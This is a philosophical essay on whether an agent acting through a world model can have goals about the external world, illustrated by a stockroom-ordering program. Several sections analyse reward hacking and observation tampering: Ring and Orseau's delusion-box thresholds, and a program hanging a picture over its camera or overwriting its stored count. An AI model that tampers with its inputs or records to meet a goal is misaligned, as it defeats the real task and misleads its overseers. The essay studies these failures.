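# Can an agent that has only a model of the world have goals about the world?

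## The question and the terms it needs

Many programs use an internal model to predict the result of each action they could take, then choose the action with the best predicted result. Such a program works only on signals, stored numbers and predictions. Can it have a goal about the world outside it, or only about its own signals and numbers? The question belongs partly to the theory of artificial agents and partly to the philosophy of mind, which has long asked how a state inside a thinker can be about something outside.

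For example, a program might run a stockroom using a camera that faces the shelf. The program stores a count of the boxes, adds to it when a delivery arrives, subtracts when a clerk logs a box out, and checks it against each new picture. Its model predicts that if it orders 60 boxes today, there will be 60 more tomorrow. The shelf holds 40 boxes, and the goal is 100.

Now a thief takes 12 boxes from the back of the shelf, out of the camera's view. The picture does not change, so the stored count stays at 40 while the shelf holds 28. The program orders 60 boxes, the count rises to 100, and the ordering stops with 88 boxes on the shelf.

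Whether the program made a mistake depends on what its count is about. If the count is about the shelf, it was wrong by 12 and the goal is still unmet. If it is about the camera's picture, there was no mistake, because a shelf of 40 would have given the same picture. If it is about the program's own bookkeeping (boxes delivered minus boxes logged out), it was right. Before the theft, the picture, the record and the shelf all agreed, so an observer who had watched the program for a year could not have told from its behaviour which of the three the goal concerned.

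### The model and its hidden variables

A world model, as the term is used here, is the set of internal states that an agent uses to predict how its surroundings change and what its actions would do. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world, on which they can try out an action before they take it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that there is still no agreed definition. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next that must be built with finite computing resources.

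The team put the agent's situation into a standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment is in some state $s$, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P^*(s' \mid s, a)$. The agent then receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(o \mid s')$. Since the state stays out of sight, the agent keeps a belief $b$, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it with every observation. If $P$ is the agent's own estimate of how the environment moves, the revision is

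$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

In words: predict from the old belief, then weight each prediction by how well it accounts for what came in.

In the stockroom, $s$ is the number of boxes on the shelf and $o$ is the picture. Suppose the model includes a 1% chance per day that somebody takes 12 boxes unseen. The next morning, the belief is 99% on 40 boxes and 1% on 28. The picture is equally likely either way, so it doesn't change those odds, whereas a scale under the shelf would distinguish the two cases immediately. The number of boxes is a hidden variable (also called a latent variable), a quantity that the program infers from its sensor readings because it cannot read it directly. The plain stored count of 40 is a cruder form of belief, with all the probability on one number.

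The asterisk on $P^*$ marks the environment's real behavior. The program has only $P$, which may contain no thieves. The formalism also uses the letter $s$ for both the boxes and the entry in the program's table of possibilities. This is convenient for engineers, but it assumes that the entry stands for the boxes, which is the point in dispute.

### What a state is about, and how it can be wrong

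A representation is an internal state that stands for something and can be right or wrong about it. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes mental representations as physical things with meaning, and uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation refers to or is about. In the stockroom, the representation is a pattern of charge in a memory chip. Its content, if the owner understands it correctly, is that there are 40 boxes on the shelf. Ink on a clipboard could have the same content.

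Reference is a narrower notion, the relation between a representation and the particular thing it picks out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the usual pattern, in which a person who believes that *a* is F has a belief about *a*, namely that it is F. So the count, if it refers at all, refers to this shelf rather than the identical one next door, and its content is that this shelf holds 40.

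Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality, or more plainly "aboutness". It has no special connection with intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, introduce it by noting that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

A state misrepresents an object when it is about that object but wrong about it. Many philosophers think that nothing counts as a representation unless it could misrepresent, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) traces to Paul Grice. The same entry distinguishes between explaining what makes a state a representation at all and explaining what gives it one content rather than another, and a theory has to do both. For example, someone could be sure that the stored count represents something without knowing whether it represents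 the shelf, the picture or the ledger.

It is hard to say what a state is about in a way that leaves room for error. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, imagine a perceptual belief that is usually caused by dogs but sometimes by foxes at a distance. If the belief is about whatever causes it, its content is "dog or fox at a distance", and it is never false. The same problem arises in the stockroom. If the state "40" is about whatever puts or keeps the program in that state, its content is something like "40 boxes, or 28 after an unseen theft", and an unseen theft can't make it false.

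Roche and Sober's other worry concerns how far out along a chain of causes the content lies. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern causes the belief. The retinal pattern is the near (proximal) cause and the dog is the far (distal) one. In the stockroom, boxes reflect light, the light changes the sensor's signal, and the signal affects the count. Near causes also do something that makes them tempting candidates for what a state is about, which Roche and Sober call screening off. Once the signals that reach the program are fixed, the boxes make no further difference to the count:

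$$\Pr(\text{count} \mid \text{signals and boxes}) = \Pr(\text{count} \mid \text{signals}).$$

This makes precise the idea that the program never touches the things its model describes. But the same is true of people. Given the state of someone's retina, the dog they are looking at makes no further difference to their belief, yet the belief is about the dog. Roche and Sober conclude that a theory on which beliefs are never about events in the external world goes too far. They are writing about organisms, and their conclusion may not apply to a stockroom program. Still, screening off cannot by itself show that the program's states are about only its signals, unless it also shows that human beliefs are about only the retina.

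### Belief states and goal states

The program stores two numbers, a count of 40 and a target of 100. After the theft, neither matches the 28 boxes on the shelf, but only the count is wrong.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew the distinction with a shopping list. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists might match word for word, but when a list and the basket disagree, the detective changes his list and the shopper changes what is in the basket (Thompson 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*). John Searle later built on the example and spoke of two directions of fit. A belief should fit the world, while the world should come to fit a desire or an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes beliefs as true or false and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied.

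So when a clerk recounts the shelf and finds 28, the program should overwrite the 40, leave the 100 alone, and order more boxes. The 40 is a belief and the 100 is a goal only because of what the program does with each when the number doesn't match the shelf.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reject accounts built on the standard formula that beliefs "aim to track the world" and desires "aim to impose themselves onto the world". The word "aim" does seem to need explaining as much as "desire" does. The contrast is still enough to distinguish the count from the target in the stockroom, but it doesn't settle *which* part of the world should come to match the target. A target of 100 could apply to the shelf, the picture, or the count itself, and those goals can call for different actions.

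### Aiming at what does not exist

The goal of having 100 boxes on the shelf is odd because no such boxes are there, and there may never be any. What, then, is the goal about?

Franz Brentano made this puzzle central to the modern discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, his 1874 book contains three theses: mental states point at things other than themselves; those things have what he called "intentional inexistence"; and all mental states, and only mental states, point at things in this way. In a 1911 appendix, he compared thinking with ordinary relations. If one thing is larger than another, or causes it, both exist. But when someone thinks of something, the thinker must exist, while "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". He therefore suggested calling thought "quasi-relational".

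Whether he always held this view is disputed. According to PhilPapers' *Brentano*, the natural reading of the 1874 passage is that thought relates the mind to objects that exist only inside it. On that reading, the program's goal would be about an item in its model rather than anything in the stockroom, which would settle the question.

Dennett and Haugeland argue that wants and beliefs are not about the ideas in a person's head. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one, so the idea can't be what they want. When the object does exist, the thought is about that object, so the belief that London is crowded is about the city and not an idea of it. The same argument applies to the program, up to a point. Its memory has held a representation of 100 boxes since the owner typed in the target, so if the goal were only to have that representation, there would be nothing left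 to do.

But the argument shows only that the goal's object is not the stored target. The object could still be the *count* in the program's own records rather than the shelf, because a count of 100 is also something the program does not yet have and could work towards.

However, Brentano's point does remove the objection that the goal can't be about boxes on the shelf just because the 100 boxes aren't there yet. People often have goals about things that aren't there yet.

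### Whose aboutness, and whose goal

Brentano claimed that only mental states have aboutness, but sentences are also about things. The common reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that sentences get their aboutness from something else. This is derived aboutness, which comes from a thing's makers or users. The word "cat", for example, is about cats because people use it to express thoughts about cats. A system has original aboutness if its states are about things without anyone giving them a meaning. Shea notes that not all meaning can be derived, because if every state got its meaning from another, there would be no meaning to pass on.

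Suppose the programmer named the stored count "boxes_on_shelf". The name helps the next programmer understand the code, but if it were changed to "x7" throughout, the program would run exactly as before, including when boxes are stolen. So the name is a clear case of derived aboutness. It is less clear whether the number has any aboutness without the name, for instance because of how it changes with deliveries and drives orders.

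Dennett and Haugeland describe a computer that holds a whole encyclopedia and answers typed questions. On the familiar view, it is a tool whose only goal, answering correctly, is artificial and derived. A chess program has more active goals, such as beating its opponent, and has states that represent the position on the board, but people still tend to say that these goals and representations are derived. Dennett and Haugeland call this thought persuasive but "not really an argument". Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived aboutness because natural selection produced ours.

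### Three questions in one

Using these terms, we can split the question of whether the program can have a goal about the boxes into at least three questions.

- Control: does the program's behaviour reliably bring about the outside state, 100 boxes on the shelf?
- Reference: does the relevant state in its model refer to the outside thing, the boxes, and not to pictures or log entries?
- Ownership: is the goal the program's own, or does it belong to the person who installed it?

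People often switch from one of these questions to another, but the answers can differ. A float valve in a cistern controls the water well, keeping it at a set level however often somebody draws it off, but few would say that anything inside the valve refers to water. After the theft, the stockroom program fails at control, since there are 88 boxes where there should be 100, but its count may still refer to the shelf. The count is wrong about the shelf only if it does refer to it. The chess program, as people usually describe it, has states about the board but no goal of its own.

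Someone can therefore consistently answer yes to one of these questions and no to another. Different questions also matter to different people. A shopkeeper who wants a full shelf may care only about control, and so about reference only as far as it helps predict when control will fail.

The main positions are these:

- The agent can have goals only about its inputs or its own model, because nothing else enters into its choices.
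- A goal that scores a hidden variable of the model, such as the number of boxes, is a goal about the world.
- Causes and information fix what a model is about; in the example of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010), thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them.
- What a state is about depends on the job that evolution, learning or training gave it, which is the family of theories called teleosemantics.
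- A model is about whatever shares its structure, as a map shares the layout of a town.
- A system's states are about whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour takes them to be about.
- A program has no aboutness of its own, only what its makers and users lend it.

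## The view that the agent can have goals only about its inputs or its model

When the thief took 12 boxes unseen, the program ordered exactly what it would have ordered with all 40 still on the shelf. It is tempting to conclude that its goal never concerned the shelf at all. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The program's choice depends only on its internal state at the time: its latest signals, its stored numbers, its model and its target.
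2. So if two situations differ outside the program but leave it in the same internal state, it chooses the same action in both.
3. The program's goal is whatever makes it choose one action over another.
4. So if a difference cannot change the choice, the goal is not about that difference.
5. The number of boxes on the shelf can differ while the internal state stays the same, and then it cannot change the choice. So the goal is about something inside the program.

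The argument gets stronger if the match lasts longer than one theft. Suppose the developer runs a second copy of the program on an office computer and feeds it exactly the same pictures and delivery notes for a year. Both copies place the same orders, but the office copy has no shelf. If a goal explains the orders of one copy, then presumably the same goal explains the identical orders of the other. The copies share a count, a target and a rule for closing the gap between the count and the target. Anyone who knew the code and the inputs could predict every order without referring to any boxes.

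The conclusion has two versions. On the input version, the agent's goal is for the camera to deliver a picture of a full shelf. On the model version, its goal is for the stored count to be 100. A clerk who typed 100 into the count by hand would satisfy the second goal but not the first.

### Controlling a perception

The control theorist William Powers came close to the input version of this view in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He thought that animals and people vary their behaviour to keep their perceptions near a reference value. A driver in a gusty crosswind constantly adjusts the steering, but the car's position in the lane, as the driver sees it, hardly changes.

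A minimal loop of this kind has a perceptual signal $p$, a target $T$ and an output $y$ proportional to the gap between them, so $y = g(T - p)$, where $g$ is the gain. The signal is the sum of the output's effect and any outside disturbance $d$, so $p = y + d$. Solving for the signal gives

$$p = \frac{gT + d}{1 + g}.$$

With a target of 100 and a gain of 99, the signal settles at 99 when nothing disturbs it. A disturbance that would have lowered it by 12 now lowers it by only 0.12.

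Someone might think that such a loop controls *only* its signal, because it does nothing about the unseen theft, which never enters $p$. But as long as the camera sees every loss, keeping the signal near the target also keeps the shelf near the target, which is the reason to build the loop. Powers's theory is compatible with saying that people control the world by controlling their perceptions of it. He also counted much more than raw sensation as perception, including relationships and principles, so a perceived number of boxes could qualify. His theory is mostly about control, and the question about reference is still open.

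### Preferring observations

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, gives goals the same mathematical form as predictions. It belongs to a broader school called predictive processing. The blog post *On Goal-Models* describes this school as treating both beliefs and goals as generative models, which assign a probability to each thing the agent might observe or do.

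In a common version, the agent has a distribution $C(o)$ that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. For each plan $\pi$ it predicts its observations, $Q(o \mid \pi)$, and it picks the plan with the lowest

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big] + \text{ambiguity}.$$

The first term measures how far the predicted observations are from the preferred ones. The second measures how unpredictable the observations would be even to someone who knew the state of the world.

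Suppose the stockroom program could hang a poster of a full shelf in front of its camera. It gives 99% of its preference to the picture of a full shelf, and it assigns a 10% chance to an order getting lost. Each situation produces one definite picture, so the ambiguity is zero. Ordering boxes then scores $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.01) \approx 0.14$. Hanging the poster scores $\ln(1/0.99) \approx 0.01$. Lower is better, so the program hangs the poster.

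Other variants put the preferences on hidden states, with $Q(s \mid \pi)$ and $C(s)$ in place of the distributions over observations. If the program gives 99% of its preference to a full *shelf*, ordering still scores 0.14, but the poster leaves the shelf at 40 boxes and scores $\ln(1/0.01) \approx 4.6$, so the program now orders boxes. Active inference therefore doesn't support the input version in particular, because a designer can put the preferences in either place. A supporter of the model version would say that even the second program has a goal only about a certain entry in its table of states, and the formula doesn't rule that out.

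*On Goal-Models* also questions treating a world model as only a generator of observations. It compares this to treating a parliament as a generator of laws, which is technically correct but leaves out the interesting part, how the laws come about.

### Fodor's solipsism

Jerry Fodor's *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980) does not endorse the argument, though it sounds as if it does. Fodor thought that mental processes are computations, and that a computation is sensitive only to the form of the representations it works on. Whether a representation is true, or what it refers to, affects the process only if it also affects the form. These claims are very close to the first two steps of the argument.

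Fodor concluded from it that psychologists should explain what people do by how they represent the world, without considering whether those representations are accurate. He didn't deny that thoughts are about the world, and he later spent years on a theory of how a thought's causes determine what it is about.

The stockroom program would run the same way if its number were a count of bottles, or not a count of anything. Someone can accept that and still think that, in this stockroom, the number is a count of boxes.

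### The delusion box

For some agents, however, the input version seems to be right. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, consider what an ideal agent would do with a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Their agents have unlimited computing power, assign a probability to every computable environment that fits their history, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Each action combines an ordinary action on the world with a small program that sets how the box will alter the next observation.

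One of these agents seeks reward. Each observation includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's utility is that reward. In the stockroom, the camera's software might send a reward of 1 for a picture of a full shelf and less for a picture with gaps. The program might have averaged 0.8 so far.

Let $P$ be the probability, by the agent's lights, that there is a delusion box, and let $r$ be its average reward without using one. If it tries the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1 every time. If the box doesn't exist, it gets at least 0. So using the box is worth at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in a world with a box and at most 1 in a world without one, so this option is worth at most $rP + (1 - P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

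$$P > rP + (1 - P), \quad \text{that is,} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

For $r = 0.8$ the threshold is about 0.83, and for $r = 0.5$ it is about 0.67. Both figures assume a perfect reward in any world without a box, which favors honest work, so the agent might well start sooner. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) points out that exploring can bring $P$ as close to 1 as you like. Doing well at the real task therefore only delays the switch, unless $r$ is already perfect.

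Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a one-off goal behaves similarly. They assume that its utility depends only on its observations and that the value of a success halves with each step it takes. If the box could produce the right observation in one step while a real delivery takes three, the agent uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{1-3}$, or one quarter. This agent ends up worse informed than the reward-seeker, which can overwrite its reward and leave its other observations unchanged.

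Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and his own remedy is to compute utility from a learned model of the environment. Even if the arguments are sound, they concern agents whose utility depends on their observations. Such agents unsurprisingly tamper with their observations, but this can't show that every agent is of that kind. Ring and Orseau describe one exception, a knowledge-seeking agent, and say that the others are interested "only in some inner value". The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also computed from its history of actions and observations, but it gains utility by ruling out possible environments. It would not keep using the box, because it cannot learn anything new about the world from observations it has written itself.

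### From "by means of" to "about"

A pilot landing in thick fog sees only dials. The pilot bases every correction on them, and so makes the same corrections on any two approaches with the same readings, even if the altimeter is wrong on one of them. But the pilot wants to reach the runway, and has failed if a wrong altimeter brings the plane down in a field. The pilot uses the dials to reach the runway, but it doesn't follow that the goal is about the dials. The fourth step of the argument from internal access relies on this inference without stating it.

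This inference has a long history. George Berkeley argued that nobody can conceive of bodies existing outside every mind, because whoever conceives of them has them in mind. *Stove’s Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World* (James Franklin, 2002) describes a competition the philosopher David Stove ran in 1985 to find the worst argument in the world. Half the marks were for how bad an argument was, and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. Stove gave himself the prize for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our own forms of perception, and so cannot know them as they are in themselves. He counted Berkeley's argument as a version of it. A parody of the same form is that we can eat oysters only under the chemical conditions that make eating possible, so we cannot eat oysters as they are in themselves.

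One could argue that the stockroom program cannot pursue boxes because it can pursue them only through its model. This argument is no better than the argument about oysters.

Franklin also compares the program to a pocket calculator. When someone types 2 + 2, we can explain how the calculator shows 4 entirely by its wiring. But somebody arranged the wiring to follow arithmetic, so we need both the wiring and arithmetic to understand why the answer is 4 and not 5. In the same way, a complete account of the program's signals doesn't exclude an explanation that mentions boxes. We need the boxes to explain why the count goes up when a delivery arrives.

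Three further problems don't depend on Stove. The first is that step 5 treats a difference that has not changed the choice as one that could not change it. After the theft, the missing boxes make no difference because information about them hasn't reached the program. If a clerk recounts the shelf, the program orders more.

Second, when the program chooses, it has neither tomorrow's picture nor tomorrow's boxes, only a prediction of each. If predicting a picture allows it to aim at that picture, then predicting boxes ought to allow it to aim at those boxes. If a prediction never allows it to aim at the thing predicted, then even the reward-seeker with its delusion box isn't after future rewards.

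The third problem is that the argument has no obvious place to stop. Once the program has the count, the picture makes no further difference to the order, and once it has computed the gap of 60, the count makes no further difference either. By the same reasoning, the goal would be about the last number the program computes before the order goes out, which nobody believes. A supporter could insist on stopping at the model, but would need some reason other than access.

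### What is left of the argument

Franklin grants that the diagnosis leaves "a genuine problem about how we can see, given we have eyes", but he objects to treating that problem as a proof that we can't see. He thinks the problem arises for humans and robots alike, and that calling perception "direct" doesn't help.

So the argument can still serve as a challenge to explain what makes the program's count about boxes, if its ordinary behaviour fits boxes, pictures and bookkeeping equally well. Storing a line in memory that says the count refers to the boxes on the shelf doesn't help, since that line is another string of symbols whose reference needs explaining. Hilary Putnam made a similar point about language, using a theorem in logic on which any sufficiently rich theory, taken as bare symbols, has interpretations that nobody intended. A causal theory of reference, he said, would be just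 more theory. Franklin considers this another case of the same bad argument and asks why the causes themselves, as opposed to a theory about them, couldn't pick out the right interpretation. That seems a fair reply, but it doesn't explain how the causes do so.

One old answer would favour the program. Franklin retells Richard Taylor's story of a train passenger who sees stones on a hillside that spell out a welcome to Wales. The passenger can take the stones as evidence of being in Wales only by assuming that somebody arranged them as a message. Taylor thought that we can likewise take our senses as evidence about the world only by assuming that somebody designed them. Few philosophers accept his conclusion that our senses had a designer, but somebody did design the stockroom program to keep track of boxes.

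The challenge is also harder to meet for some programs than for others. A very simple program might have a single number that rises and falls with the picture, and nothing inside it that distinguishes a full shelf from a picture of one. The input version is a serious candidate for that program. A program that can predict that a poster would change the picture but leave the shelf at 40 does have something inside it that distinguishes them, and its choice between posters and deliveries depends on whether its target applies to the picture or the shelf.

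### The experience machine

People also act only through their internal states, so it matters whether their goals are limited to their own experiences. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. He expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took this as a refutation of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself. A refusal suggests that the person wants to write a novel, not just have the experience of writing one.

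Most people refuse the original offer to plug into the experience machine. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that only 16% of the 79 people Dan Weijers asked would plug in. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a shorter version by Hindriks and Douven, which 71% refused. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, the share who would accept rose from 29% to 53%. That may be because the pill leaves contact with the world intact, or because a pill is less strange than a machine.

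Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice by telling students that they had been living in an experience machine all along and asking whether they wanted to unplug. Each condition had 24 students, according to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*. 87% preferred to stay in the machine when their real life was in a maximum security prison, and 50% did when it was the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever one already has. A team replicated his main finding in 2018, according to FORRT's *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025), De Brigard still cites status quo bias, along with risk aversion, against Nozick's reading.

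But the same bias affects the reversed choice, this time in favour of the machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to remove it by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Of 82 people, 54.5% thought the machine would be best for him. Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter to well-being.

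Rowland noticed that Boris's two lives differ in pleasure as well as in reality. Someone could value both and still send Boris to the machine because life there is so much more enjoyable. This would also explain why De Brigard's students were keener to avoid prison than Monaco. So Rowland ran a version with 81 people in which both lives would be equally long and happy, and 73 of them chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a severe flaw that he offered no option for saying the lives were equally good. It is a flaw, but it probably doesn't undermine the result. Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two answers.

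A later survey by Weijers is harder to interpret. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should accept a place in a machine. In a second group of 101, who read that their family and friends had all entered machines of their own, 68% did. Perhaps the people in the first group wanted to stay with their actual families. But life outside the machine is also less pleasant without family, so even someone who cared only about experience would have more reason to accept in the second case.

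All these surveys record people's answers about an imaginary case, and several were about what would be best *for* someone, which is a question about well-being. People can want things that do nothing for their own well-being, so some answers that the researchers treated as mistakes are more useful here than the percentages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a philosopher in a study by Löhr who refused the machine because "I cannot ignore my husband and son". This answer did not follow the instructions, which were to set such things aside, but it is quite direct evidence about goals, because the machine could supply the experience of a husband and son, and this person turned it down for the sake of the real ones.

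That answer is hard to explain if an agent can have goals only about its inputs. Someone who thinks the goals are about the model can reply that the philosopher was acting on a thought about a husband and son, which is true. But it doesn't follow that the philosopher's goal was about the thought, just as the pilot's reliance on the dials doesn't show that the pilot's goal is about the dials.

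## The view that a goal set on a hidden variable of the model is a goal about the world

Suppose the shelf holds 40 boxes and the stockroom program can take one of three actions. It can order 60 boxes, which lowers its score by 5. It can hang a picture of a full shelf in front of its camera, which lowers its score by 1 and will also bring the stored count to 100 at the next check. Or it can overwrite the stored count with 100, which also lowers its score by 1. Meeting the goal raises its score by 10. The owner could set the goal on the camera's reading, on the stored count, or on the number of boxes that the program's present model predicts.

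| Action | Goal: a reading of 100 | Goal: a stored count of 100 | Goal: 100 boxes, as the present model predicts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 60 boxes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hang the picture | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Overwrite the count | −1 | 9 | −1 |

Overwriting the count doesn't change what the camera sees, so under the first goal it only costs money. The middle column assumes that the program scores the result before a new picture corrects the count.

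The program computes all nine scores from its internal states, but only the third goal leads it to order boxes. The argument from internal access applies equally to all three goals, so it can't establish which one a program has.

The table also counts against the model version of that argument, in which the program's goal is for its stored count to be 100. That goal is the middle column, and a program with the third goal rejects the action that gets a count of 100 with the smallest deduction from its score. We can add a fourth action to test whether the program's goal is instead for its *prediction* to be 100 boxes. With this action, the program rewrites its model so that it always predicts 100 boxes, and 1 is deducted from the score. The program has to score this action with its current model, which predicts 40 boxes on the shelf tomorrow, so the action scores −1. The program therefore isn't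 trying to make its predictions high, even though it uses them to choose.

To have the third goal, a program needs separate entries in its model for the boxes, the picture and its own stored count. If it has only a single number, the second and third goals are the same. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* formalizes this kind of separation by distinguishing among the state of the environment, the agent's internal state, its actions and its observations. It then classifies each utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) by what it scores.

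On this view, a program has a goal about the world when its utility function scores a hidden variable, such as the number of boxes.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard developed this idea for agents that must learn their model from experience. He starts with the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. He can't see or hear them, so he relies on his mental model, and he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. If he watches a film that evening, he will see and hear false information, but he will use it to update his model of a make-believe world, not his model of the real one.

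His agent computes its utility in two steps. First, it takes its history $h$ of actions and observations and picks the model that best explains it:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $q$ is a candidate program for the environment, and $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ would produce those observations in response to those actions. The prior $\rho(q)$ favours short programs and halves with each extra bit of length. Second, the agent considers each history $z$ that the model's hidden states could have had, scores it, and takes the weighted average:

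$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

Suppose again that the model of the stockroom gives a 1% chance to an unseen theft of 12 boxes. An order of 60 then leaves 100 boxes on the shelf with probability 0.99 and 88 otherwise. The goal is worth 9.9 on average, so the order scores 4.9.

The designer can't write the goal as "maximise variable 17", because nobody knows in advance what variables the learned model will have. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a description, which the agent matches to some structure in its model after learning the model. The description could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent must find both John Smith and his health in its model.

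The description might match nothing, or several things, so the method needs some true assumptions about the environment. Hibbard thinks designers can supply these for agents in the physical world. The method would fail if they knew nothing about the environment, but he doubts that any other method would do better, since a reward signal that accurately specifies what an agent should do already contains a great deal of knowledge.

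### An agent that guesses what it cannot see

Hibbard's first example has three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change at each step by these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \text{ with probability } 0.99, \text{ otherwise the opposite};$$
$$r_t = s_{t-1}; \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a switch that replaces what it sees with any two values it chooses, which is a simple delusion box. At each step it guesses the value of $r$, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 if not. Its actions don't affect the three variables.

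During a training period, the agent has to discover the third variable. The two visible values usually run through a cycle of seven pairs before they repeat. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to represent seven positions in a cycle, but three have eight. The agent can also use the switch for a few steps and then release it. The visible values usually resume the cycle at the point they would have reached without the switch, so something must have kept track of the position while the agent wasn't observing it. Hibbard wrote a program that tried all 1,458 models of the simplest suitable form, and only the rules above, without the 1% of exceptions, reproduced the sequence.

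The stockroom program could learn the difference between its shelf and its picture in the same way. If it hung the picture for a day and then took it down, the camera would show the shelf with that day's deliveries on it.

Once the agent has its model, let $p$ be the probability, given its history, that the unseen variable is true. Guessing "true" has an expected utility of $p$, and guessing "false" has $1 - p$, so the best it can expect is

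$$\max(p,\, 1 - p).$$

This is close to 1 when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and it is one half when $p$ is one half. The agent therefore does better the more it knows, and using the switch cuts off its source of knowledge. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it watches and 0.5 if it blinds itself. Under his rules, though, the watching agent could be right every time, because $r$ copies the value $s$ had one step earlier, which the agent has just seen.

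After the agent uses the switch, its knowledge fades. At each blind step there is a 1% chance that $s$ flips unnoticed, and the flip then passes through the cycle. The agent's guess is wrong if an odd number of the flips that affect the answer have happened. In seven blind steps there are four chances for such a flip, so the guess is right with probability $(1 + 0.98^4)/2$, or about 0.96. After 70 steps the probability is about 0.72, and after 350 it is about 0.51. The switch would let the agent show itself any values it liked, but its utility doesn't depend on what it sees. It can predict that using the switch would make its guesses less accurate, so it leaves the switch alone.

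In a second example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that it does observe. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random, and the agent has to guess it one step ahead. An agent that watches the variable is certain of three values in four and has an even chance of guessing the other, so it averages 0.875. A blind agent averages 0.5. So a goal can be about a variable that the camera reports directly without being about the camera's report.

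### How far the examples reach

Hibbard acknowledges that he has two examples and no general proof. Both examples are also easier than the stockroom, because the agent gets its utility by guessing, and in a guessing game more information can only help.

The stockroom program has to change something. It rejects the picture because the picture adds no boxes to the shelf, which is a simpler reason than Hibbard's agent has. But it has much less reason to keep watching. A scale under the shelf would reveal a theft, and the program could then order 72 boxes instead of 60. If the larger order cost no more, the scale would raise the program's expected score from 4.9 to 5, so it would be worth at most 0.1. If the program's model contained no thieves, the expected score would be 5 with or without the scale, so the scale would be worth nothing to the program.

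That last case is close to a limit that Hibbard points out. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so further observation has no extra value under its utility function. He replied in 2015 that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. This doesn't fully remove the worry, because the agent's choice depends on how random its *model* is. A program with a wrong but deterministic model might switch off its camera to save a little electricity, which would be careless, but its goal would still be to have 100 boxes.

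### The variable in the model and the thing on the shelf

Hibbard notes that the variable $r'$ in the agent's utility function belongs to the agent's model, not to the environment. In his 2015 book he explains that utility would ideally depend directly on the state of the environment, but agents have no direct access to that state, so a learned model is their best option.

The goal doesn't have to be about the agent's history, even though $u(h)$ is a function of that history, which contains only the agent's own actions and observations. A critic could object that this makes it just a complicated goal about readings, but a pilot's goal doesn't have to be about the dials either. It is essential that the history includes actions. If the stockroom program judged the shelf by its camera images alone, it could fool itself by hanging a picture in front of the camera. Because its history includes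 the fact that it hung the picture, it can discount what the camera then shows. Ring and Orseau's agents compute their utility from observations alone, which is why their results don't conflict with Hibbard's.

This explains why the goal isn't about readings, but not what makes $r'$ stand for $r$. A reader can easily pair the two because Hibbard prints the rules for both, and they are the same. The agent has only $r'$. Its description of the goal, "the variable that I don't observe", picks out one variable within the model but doesn't connect it to anything outside.

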